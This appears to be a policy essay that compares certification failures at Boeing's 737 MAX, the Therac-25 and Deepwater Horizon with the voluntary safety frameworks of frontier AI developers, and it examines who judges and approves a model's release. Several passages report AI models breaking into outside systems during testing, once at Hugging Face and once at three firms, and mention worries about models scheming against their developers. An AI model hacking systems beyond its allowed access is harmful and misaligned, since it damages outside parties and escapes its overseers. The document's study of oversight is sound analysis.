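# Failures of self-certification in aviation, medical devices and offshore drilling as warnings for voluntary AI safety frameworks

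## Who certifies whom: self-certification, delegation and voluntary AI frameworks

Safety certification is the process of deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell or use. A public body makes that decision for airliners and medicines, but for the most capable general-purpose AI models it is mostly left to the company that built the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other developers of these models have each published a document listing the abilities they would consider dangerous in a model and the precautions they intend to take once a model has them.

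Critics of this arrangement compare it with three older failures. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, while its maker kept concluding that the machine could not be at fault. In April 2010, a well blew out at the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. The rig's regulator also collected the government's income from drilling. The critics conclude that deadlines and competition weaken safety checks when the developer runs them.

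None of the three cases matches the AI arrangement exactly. Boeing, for example, answered to a regulator that could refuse to certify its aircraft, while an AI developer bound only by its own framework does not answer to a regulator with that kind of power. Any comparison therefore has to start by identifying who did each part of the certification work.

### Five roles

Someone has to set the standard, such as a limit on how often a part may fail or a list of things a model must not be able to do. Someone has to produce evidence through tests, trials or engineering analysis, and someone has to judge whether it meets the standard. Someone then has to decide whether to release the product, and someone needs the power to stop it afterwards by grounding a fleet, recalling a machine or withdrawing a model.

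Under full government approval, the regulator keeps every role except producing the evidence. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States runs the clinical trials itself. The Food and Drug Administration decides what the trials must show, reads the results, grants or refuses approval and can later withdraw it.

Under self-certification, a maker declares that its own product meets a safety standard, without prior approval from an outside body. American cars are sold this way. The government sets standards for brakes, seat belts and other features, and the carmaker certifies that its cars comply. The standards are still binding, because the road safety regulator can test cars already on sale and order a recall.

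In delegated certification, a regulator with legal power to approve a product lets the maker's employees carry out part of the approval on its behalf, and can revoke that delegation. A voluntary AI framework is a document in which a developer sets its own risk thresholds and states what it will do when a model reaches them, with no regulator involved.

| Arrangement | Example | Sets the standard | Produces the evidence | Judges the evidence | Decides on release | Can stop or recall |
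|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full government approval | New medicine (US) | Regulator | Maker | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator |
| Delegated certification | Airliner (US) | Regulator | Maker | Regulator, partly through the maker's employees | Regulator, partly through the maker's employees | Regulator |
| Self-certification under a binding standard | Car (US) | Regulator | Maker | Maker | Maker | Regulator |
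| Voluntary framework | Frontier AI model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The maker produces the evidence in every row. Drug companies test their own drugs, so the complaint that AI companies test their own models is weak by itself. The stronger complaint is that the AI developer also writes the standard and interprets the result.

### Delegation, and the two certificates an aircraft needs

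The table lists formal powers, but a regulator may lack the staff to use them. The FAA delegates for roughly that reason. According to Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, Congress allowed the FAA to delegate work to manufacturers if it monitored them, and expanded that authority in 2018, before the 737 MAX accidents. The FAA's programme for delegating to companies is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Its defenders argue that it gives a small agency the use of the industry's engineers, who know the aircraft better than anyone. A 2013 government report found that people outside the FAA carried out more than 90 percent of certification tasks.

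Brookings does not treat that figure as a problem in itself. Air safety regulators in other countries also delegate, as do other parts of the US government. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, lets slaughterhouse employees do part of hog inspection. Delegation becomes a problem when the agency can no longer follow the work it has handed over.

Which approvals the regulator has delegated also matters, because an airliner needs two separate ones. Boeing needs a type certificate for the design of each model, then an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds, confirming that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

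The two approvals catch different mistakes. A design flaw affects every aircraft built to that design, and inspecting a finished aircraft against the drawings won't reveal it. If a worker forgets a bolt, only that aircraft is dangerous, and the design may be sound. A regulator can take back one kind of approval and leave the other with the manufacturer, so news that the FAA has withdrawn or restored Boeing's authority means little unless it specifies which certificate is involved.

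The design question has a rough counterpart in AI. Copies of a model are identical, so they don't need individual checks for assembly faults, but developers keep releasing altered versions, and someone must decide when one needs a new examination. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing a new model before its first release outside Google, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version gets another full assessment only if Google itself judges that the version has meaningfully greater abilities and that the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

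### Where the frameworks came from

The idea of such a framework came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In it, Anthropic defined levels of capability, set the safeguards each would require, and promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google published the first version of its framework in May 2024.

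That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish documents of this kind. Four more signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes six signatories that had published nothing, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

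Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's newest edition listed in METR's *Published company policies* is version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and is the ninth since 2023. Google's is version 3.1, from April 2026, which was still current in late September according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

OpenAI's position is less settled. Version 2 of its framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026 because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's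 risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and OpenAI described matching their rigour as a goal.

Laws in California and the European Union now cover some of the same subjects as voluntary AI frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to match its practices to those laws. OpenAI's own framework goes beyond what they require. Anthropic still calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "our voluntary framework".

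### What the frameworks contain

Most of them share a skeleton of capability thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and internal sign-off, though the companies fill it in differently.

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would call for stronger precautions. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve documents. The most common ones concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level would create a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI also requires safeguards while developing it. Models can cause harm during development too. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into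 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

AI companies have no common standard for setting thresholds, and they define the automation of AI research differently. Google's highest level is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation.

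Anthropic defines that doubling as one year bringing as much progress as two years would have brought before. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms each triple in a normal year. Effective scale then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two, so a year at double pace means growth of about 81 times, not 18. Google also has a threshold for accelerating progress, but it gives no number, only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so the same model could meet one company's threshold and not the other's.

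Evaluations test how close a model is to a threshold. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each main one, in case a model reaches the main threshold before its next scheduled assessment. It also tries to give the model extra tools and computing power during the test. Without them, a model may fail at a task that a determined user could get it to do, and the test would make it look safer than it is. METR found that only seven of the twelve companies committed to testing a model's full abilities in this way, fewer than for any of the other eight elements it looked for.

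The safeguards are either security measures or deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) from theft. Deployment measures limit what users can do with the model, for example by blocking dangerous requests, monitoring use and closing accounts. All twelve companies describe deployment measures, and eleven describe security for the weights. Google recommends a security level for each of its main thresholds, using a scale from the research institute RAND, but it can accept a lower level if the protection matches what other companies give similar models.

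Fewer companies committed to stopping. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine documents and for halting development in eight. Those counts include a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. The new version makes some commitments depend on what competitors do.

### Who signs off

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the added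 risk small.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a process in which internal reports lead to a recommendation on whether to deploy. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, makes the recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Google is less specific about who decides, saying that an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before release. It concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

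In conventional risk management, an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk it will accept, before it analyses any particular hazard. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that emerging practice at frontier developers often departs from such established methods. Under Google's wording, for example, a threshold fixed in advance determines when the company examines a model more closely, but the word "acceptable" leaves much of the decision about what risk to accept until the results are in.

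Anthropic commits to a yearly third-party check on whether it followed its own procedures, and to outside review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot block a release.

OpenAI's Astra model is an example of how these roles are divided in practice. In August 2026, the company judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and paused work on the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on September 1, after further evaluations, that Astra did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, judged the evidence against it, ordered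 the pause and made the decision to release Astra.

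## The argument from past failures, premise by premise

The critics' objection to this arrangement does not depend on OpenAI having judged Astra wrongly. They expect any company that writes, applies and enforces its own safety rules to get worse at it under pressure, because makers of other dangerous products did. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. In the past cases, the maker produced and judged most of the safety evidence while under pressure to meet deadlines and earn revenue.
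2. This contributed to the accidents.
3. Frontier developers are in the same position in the respects that mattered.
4. No other safeguard makes up for it.

Therefore, one should expect the safety assurance that frontier developers run for themselves to erode.

The premises that makers judged their own evidence and that this helped cause the accidents are historical, and each may be true of some accidents but not others. The premises that AI developers resemble those makers and that other safeguards are lacking are about the present. The conclusion is only about the quality of a company's checks, which can get worse for years without an accident.

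### Boeing as a warning and as a standard

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made an early version of the comparison in *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (July 2024). Boeing had withheld information from regulators about a flaw in its flight software, and the group cited this as an example of how easily profit overrides safety. It added that AI executives are competing for a personal legacy as well as for money.

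Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* gives a longer list of precedents. Forum AI evaluates models for political bias, so it stands to gain if outside testing becomes standard. The paper cites meatpackers, sellers of patent medicines and builders who vouched for their own buildings, as well as the 737 MAX. In each case, buyers could not see the danger. A 737 MAX passenger had no way of knowing that software might push the aircraft's nose down. If buyers can't tell a careful maker from a careless one, the market won't punish carelessness until people have been hurt.

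Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, use Boeing as an example of outside oversight rather than as a warning about self-certification. They write that if Boeing found a structural problem in testing, it would not be the only one deciding whether the plane could fly, whereas an AI company makes the equivalent decision alone. Their evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic found that its models had hacked three other firms some months earlier, because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. Nobody had noticed at the time, and the public knows only because Anthropic chose to publish what it found.

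So Boeing serves both as the failure to avoid and as a standard that AI companies fall short of. The two uses are compatible if a weak outside check is better than none. Certification failed at Boeing even with a regulator in charge, so a company without a regulator would probably do worse.

That step can be disputed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that government approval makes buyers less attentive to safety and spares companies the work of earning buyers' trust. If so, approval that rests on the maker's own work could be worse than no approval. Buyers of AI at least know that no regulator has approved the model. But they still can't inspect it, and on that point Forum AI's argument is stronger.

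### How a departure from the rules becomes normal

The most developed version of the critics' argument relies on sociologist Diane Vaughan's concept of "normalization of deviance", the process by which a departure from a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Vaughan coined the term in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had recorded damage to its booster seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable.

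This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Vaughan's account is an alternative to the more familiar one, in which a manager knowingly risks lives for profit. The difference affects the remedy. Firing a manager solves the problem only if that manager acted in bad faith, and adding rules does little if people were already following the rules as they had come to understand them.

A good safety record can mislead. If each flight carries a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, twenty flights in a row will still go well about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Twenty safe flights are therefore very weak evidence of whether the risk is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000, though managers will probably see them as proof of safety.

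In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) take four mechanisms from this literature and look for them at AI developers. Their historical cases are the 737 MAX, Challenger and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

**Production pressure** makes safety work look like delay. Gradually, people stop having to show that a launch is safe, and those who object have to show that it is dangerous. Barkett and colleagues see the same shift at AI companies, which compete with one another while the United States competes with China.

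The mistake in the flight example is **false assurance from past success**. An AI developer makes the same mistake when it concludes that a model and its tests were sound because the model passed the tests, went on sale and caused no catastrophe.

**Structural secrecy** occurs when the division of labour in a large organisation keeps information from the people who could act on it, even though nobody is deliberately hiding it. A red team, whose job is to attack a model and find its weaknesses, may record a serious problem but have no say over the release.

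**Erosion of independent oversight** happens when a regulator works with a company for so long that it trusts the company when it should be checking its work. In AI there was little independent oversight to erode. Developers define, run and enforce their own evaluations, and most of the expertise needed to check them develops inside the same companies. Barkett and colleagues equate this with the "self-certification" that Congress criticised at Boeing, although the FAA had delegated its powers without giving them up.

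The evidence that these mechanisms operate in AI companies is thinner than the evidence from the accidents. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for the claim that the burden of proof has already shifted, but three date from 2014 to 2018, years before any developer had a safety framework. They also cite safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. This is better evidence because the researchers saw the decisions being made, though people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. OpenAI's pause in work on Astra is evidence against the claim, since the company accepted at least a delay out of caution.

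Barkett and colleagues concede much of this. They say resignations and rewritten policies could come from a company that is learning or one that is slipping, and they propose a test to tell which. They also grant that AI developers know far more about such dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but argue that awareness doesn't help unless the organisation changes. They admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

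### Six lessons, and a disagreement about the danger

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions from safety engineering in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars, replacing "Speed" with AUC, a common score for a model's accuracy. They list six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters. The last column of the table gives the nearest of the four mechanisms above, though the matches are approximate.

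| Lesson in Kroll and colleagues | What goes wrong | One of their examples | Nearest mechanism in Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | The organisation underestimates the danger | Therac-25 | False assurance from past success |
| Incentives | Growth and deadlines outrank safety | 737 MAX | Production pressure |
| Permanent rush cultures | Staff make up lost time by cutting safety margins | Chernobyl | Production pressure |
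| No bad news | Staff hide problems, or managers ignore them | Silicon Valley Bank | Structural secrecy |
| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Parts that each work as designed combine to cause an accident | Chernobyl | None |
| Kick the can | Designers leave hard decisions, and the blame, to the operator | Uber's 2018 self-driving car crash | None |

The lesson about components means that a certifier would have to examine the whole system around a model, including contractors, networks and monitoring staff, even if the model passes every test. Anthropic's break-ins required both a model that could hack and a contractor's mistake with a network connection, and a test of the model alone would have missed the contractor's mistake.

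The two groups disagree about what the danger is. Barkett and colleagues worry about models that scheme against their developers, and about a failure too large to recover from. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself and about risks from hypothetical future inventions. They think these questions distract from the harm that people, organisations and software together cause now, often to people who are already disadvantaged. They also deny that AI is too new for established safety methods to handle, while Barkett and colleagues think AI systems are harder to understand than anything the earlier organisations managed.

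Critics of frontier frameworks therefore can't simply count Kroll and colleagues as allies. The six lessons apply directly to cyberattacks by AI models, one of the dangers the frameworks cover, because these attacks stopped being hypothetical in 2026. But Kroll and colleagues would object to thresholds like the one for a model that could automate all AI research, no matter who judged whether a model had reached them.

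They also describe a case in which a company's own rules constrained it. Large internet companies employ site reliability engineers, who keep services running and can delay new features when a service has failed too often. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9 percent of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up that allowance, the company delays new features. Managers can override the rule, but overriding it is deliberately difficult and leads to a formal review.

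Kroll and colleagues credit this success to engineers who persuaded managers to commit in advance to the company's long-term reputation. Where safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, they expect only outside pressure, such as regulation, to work. So self-imposed rules do not always erode. The claim that no other safeguard makes up for self-judging depends partly on how much a developer stands to lose from a safety failure.

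The risk of being blamed for a crash does not seem to have stopped Boeing from skimping on safety. According to Brookings, some analysts had thought this risk would keep aircraft makers careful, because crashes tend to come soon after a company cuts corners and investigators trace them to whoever is responsible.

Companies can also monitor one another. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) found that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. Those are successes for voluntary action, but both industries also had regulators.

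### Cases chosen because they failed

Researchers studied these accidents because something had gone badly wrong, which limits what the cases can prove. Suppose the makers of 1,000 products judged their own safety evidence under deadline pressure, and five of the products led to disaster. Someone who studied only the disasters would find both conditions every time, whether there were five disasters or 500. To learn whether the arrangement is dangerous, they would need to know what share of these products led to disaster and how that compares with the share among products that outsiders judged.

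Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how erosion works, not how often it ends in failure. They chose famous failures because investigators had opened the files, whereas organisations that have not failed keep theirs closed. This is a sensible reason, but it leaves them without a comparison with organisations that did not fail. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review covered studies that applied Vaughan's concept, so it too provides little evidence about organisations in which standards held.

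Kroll and colleagues mention one case that comes closer to a comparison. By their account, the USS Scorpion is the only vessel ever lost in an accident under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme to assure the quality of its submarines' hulls. The Navy had shortened the Scorpion's overhaul, cutting safety-critical work, to get it back to sea. The same organisation took its time over many other ships, but this is still a single loss, and investigators never settled what sank the Scorpion.

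### The case for letting makers do the work

Defenders of delegation rely on aviation's experience with the practice, which extends well beyond a handful of accidents. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) traces delegation to at least 1927. That year the government appointed fifty doctors to examine pilots, according to an FAA chronology. It began appointing engineers in 1940 and whole organisations in 1956. By 2004, about 13,600 people and organisations outside the FAA were doing 90 percent of its certification work, according to *Aviation Safety* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. In June 2022, 79 organisations held an Organization Designation Authorization, according to the FAA's *Aircraft Certification by the Numbers*.

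The complaint about delegation also dates back to at least 1973, when Congressman Jack Brooks said that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". At the same hearing, the head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said that the problems his agency had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation rather than from the idea itself.

The main argument for delegation is expertise. After the 737 MAX crashes, the transportation secretary appointed a panel of aviation experts, the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) counted about 7,500 outside designees and some 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service. The panel noted that FAA employees often come from industry but can lose touch with the newest technology once they leave it. Model Republic's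 *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a similar case for letting AI companies lead, which was that they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep up. Barkett and colleagues treat the companies' greater knowledge as a reason not to let them lead, because if it stays inside the companies, outsiders become less able to check them every year.

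However, the FAA's designees may not approve unproven technologies, exemptions or departures from policy. The Special Committee described these decisions as inherently governmental functions, and delegating routine work is supposed to free the agency's own staff to handle them. A frontier AI model consists largely of unproven technology, so under a rule like the FAA's, many of the hardest questions about it would stay with the regulator.

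The other argument is cost. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to stop delegating (Associated Press, *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets*, 2019). The Cato Institute also argues that an agency that attracts scrutiny only after accidents will always ask for more safety than the public would pay for.

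Airline travel has also become safer. The Special Committee reported that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. In testimony printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The State of Airline Safety* (2023), Elwell said the risk of a fatal accident had fallen 94 percent since 1997. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted one fatal accident worldwide for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

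None of these comparisons includes the 737 MAX crashes. Both happened in fiscal year 2019, but Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines were flying the planes, so the US rate leaves out all 346 deaths. Those deaths would have added about 35 per 100 million passengers to the US rate, given that roughly one billion passengers fly in the United States each year. IATA's two comparison periods happen to skip 2018 and 2019. Starting from fiscal year 1996 also makes the improvement look larger, because that year included the ValuJet and TWA 800 disasters.

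Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss. A country can delegate most of its certification work for decades and still have very safe airlines, but the record doesn't establish that delegation made them safe, since the Special Committee credited technology, training, procedures and oversight together. It also leaves open whether the FAA supervised delegated companies closely enough. At the hearing where Elwell cited the record, the transportation department's inspector general said his office had found in 2015 that the FAA's oversight of those companies was not based on risk. The record is also weak evidence about a new design because it was built up by older aircraft.

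The Special Committee warned against dismantling delegation. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process for the 737 MAX. This finding deserves some caution because the committee described its review as "collaborative, not investigatory" and had no mandate to find fault. But if the finding is right, it helps the critics as much as the defenders, because Barkett and colleagues' central claim is that an organisation can comply with every safety process and still have a disaster.

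### What the comparison can predict

Investigators can use an analogy with past failures to decide where to look. If production pressure affects AI developers as it did NASA, staff who want to delay a release will have to prove that it is dangerous. If past success is creating false assurance, companies will cite uneventful releases as a reason to test the next model less. One place to check for this is Google's rule on when a later version needs a full assessment. If there is structural secrecy, the people who approve a release will not have seen the most worrying test results. Investigators could test each of these predictions against internal records without waiting for an accident.

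The comparison with past failures cannot supply a probability of an AI disaster. IATA can calculate an accident rate because airlines make nearly 40 million flights a year and everyone agrees on what counts as a flight. AI has no agreed equivalent. The unit could be a conversation, a model release or a year of a company's operations, and each would give a different rate. Even with an agreed unit, a few accidents picked for their severity could not show how often accidents happen.

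Barkett and colleagues suggest that a large AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too hard to understand for anyone to learn from it. If so, critics can argue that even a small chance of such a failure would justify outside checks. But that argument depends mainly on how much harm an AI system could do, which can't be inferred from the history of Boeing or the Therac-25.

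## Employees who certify their employer's product: the Boeing 737 MAX

After the two 737 MAX crashes, congressional investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The fullest account based on them is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of it quotes Boeing's own emails and design documents, and two reviews from outside Congress support its main findings on oversight. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities wrote one, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), and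 the Transportation Department's inspector general wrote the other.

### How the delegation worked

Boeing's unit under the FAA's ODA programme consisted of about 1,500 employees, known during the 737 MAX project as authorized representatives. Boeing appointed, paid and supervised them, but they had to decide as the FAA would when judging whether a design met the regulations.

In rough outline, Boeing divided the work on a new model into certification plans, each covering one area of the aircraft and listing the tests and documents the company would produce. The FAA decided which plans and documents to review itself and which to delegate. Boeing's engineers then produced evidence that the design complied. For a delegated item, an authorized representative checked the evidence and made the official finding. The FAA was responsible for reviewing the representatives' work, focusing mostly on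 the riskiest parts, and only the FAA could issue the type certificate.

The FAA meant to keep novel and safety-critical items for itself, but it could hand one over later in the project.

Before the ODA programme, the Boeing engineers who acted as the FAA's representatives got their authority directly from the agency, and each had a contact there who oversaw their work. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that people used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. Under the ODA, Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the agency. The FAA wanted this arrangement, partly because its experts were receiving too many inquiries, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it kept representatives from raising concerns freely.

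The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. There was about one engineer for every 60 representatives. The office also covered the 747, 767, 777 and 787, with two technical staff for each programme.

### Why the aircraft had MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, engineers had to mount the new engines higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Engine thrust tended to push the nose up further, which could cause a stall, a loss of lift from the wings. In one steep test manoeuvre the pilot's control column also went slack, although FAA rules required its resistance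 to change smoothly.

Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When these did not solve the problem, it turned to software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, reacted to a high angle of attack by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s.

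Each 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had already designed a more cautious version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, with limited power. The pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the column. On the 737 MAX, MCAS could activate repeatedly, and pulling back did not stop it.

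The first version of the MCAS flight-control software for the 737 MAX worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees.

### How one rating decided the number of sensors

Engineers rate each possible failure by how bad it would be. This hazard classification fixes how rare they must show the failure to be. The limits in general use for airliners are:

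| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly less safety margin or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

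Under FAA guidance, a single fault must also never be able to cause a catastrophe, however rare the fault is.

Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours and that every such reading activates MCAS. A single sensor would then just meet the reliability requirement for a major failure. Its error rate would be 100 times too high if the failure were hazardous and 10,000 times too high if it were catastrophic.

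If MCAS had a second sensor and acted only when the two agreed, both would have to be wrong in the same hour to trigger it by mistake. If their faults are independent, the chance of that is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion, which is a tenth of the limit for a catastrophic failure. The real chance would be higher, since one bad repair procedure could affect both sensors, or one could stay broken unnoticed for weeks. Still, a designer could omit the second sensor if the failure was major but not if it was catastrophic.

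The correct hazard rating for an unwanted MCAS activation depended on how fast pilots would react. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to one and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing wrote in later documents that a typical pilot reacted in about four seconds, which is also what federal guidance assumes. A rating of "major" was therefore reasonable only if nearly every crew reacted that quickly, including airline pilots who had never heard of MCAS.

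Boeing's engineers knew that a failure's rating could depend on what the crew was told. In a 2014 email about a different fault, in which MCAS does not work when it should, one engineer wrote that the failure was minor if the crew got a warning and major if not. Boeing had considered a dedicated MCAS warning light but decided to use another system's existing light.

The ten-second result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

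### What Boeing told the FAA

In the spring of 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. The minutes record a worry that presenting it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's main aims for the 737 MAX was to let pilots of the previous model fly it without simulator training. The group decided, and an authorized representative agreed, to keep the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, speed trim.

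Boeing's lawyer wrote to the committee in 2020 that the company had never hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the software to regulators by name and called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But it objected that Boeing had described MCAS in a way that made it look routine to FAA staff, who had to decide which of hundreds of features to examine closely.

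The FAA wrote 88 issue papers on features of the 737 MAX that raised questions for certification, but none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the agency would probably have written one if its technical staff had fully understood the software. The panel believed such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots control with the column.

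Test flights then showed that the 737 MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On March 30, 2016, two senior managers approved a stronger MCAS. It could now activate at low speed and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed. One of the two managers, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told investigators that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly, and that he had not heard of the ten-second test.

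About three hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Boeing's chief technical pilot did.

Some people at the FAA knew about the change. The agency's own test pilots had taken part in flights affected by it, but their office did not tell the group responsible for pilot training or the office that oversaw Boeing's representatives. Both learned of the stronger version only after the first crash.

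In April 2015 the FAA initially decided to review the safety analysis of the stabilizer, which covered MCAS, itself rather than delegate the review to Boeing. Boeing submitted a new version in November 2016. The FAA accepted it the next month and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a second analysis, of the flight-control computer, because it needed corrections, but at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The aircraft received its type certificate on March 8.

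Boeing's staff asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another employee in the certification unit asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. An engineer also asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought they were not, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could over time end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. According to the House committee, Boeing did not pass these concerns to the FAA.

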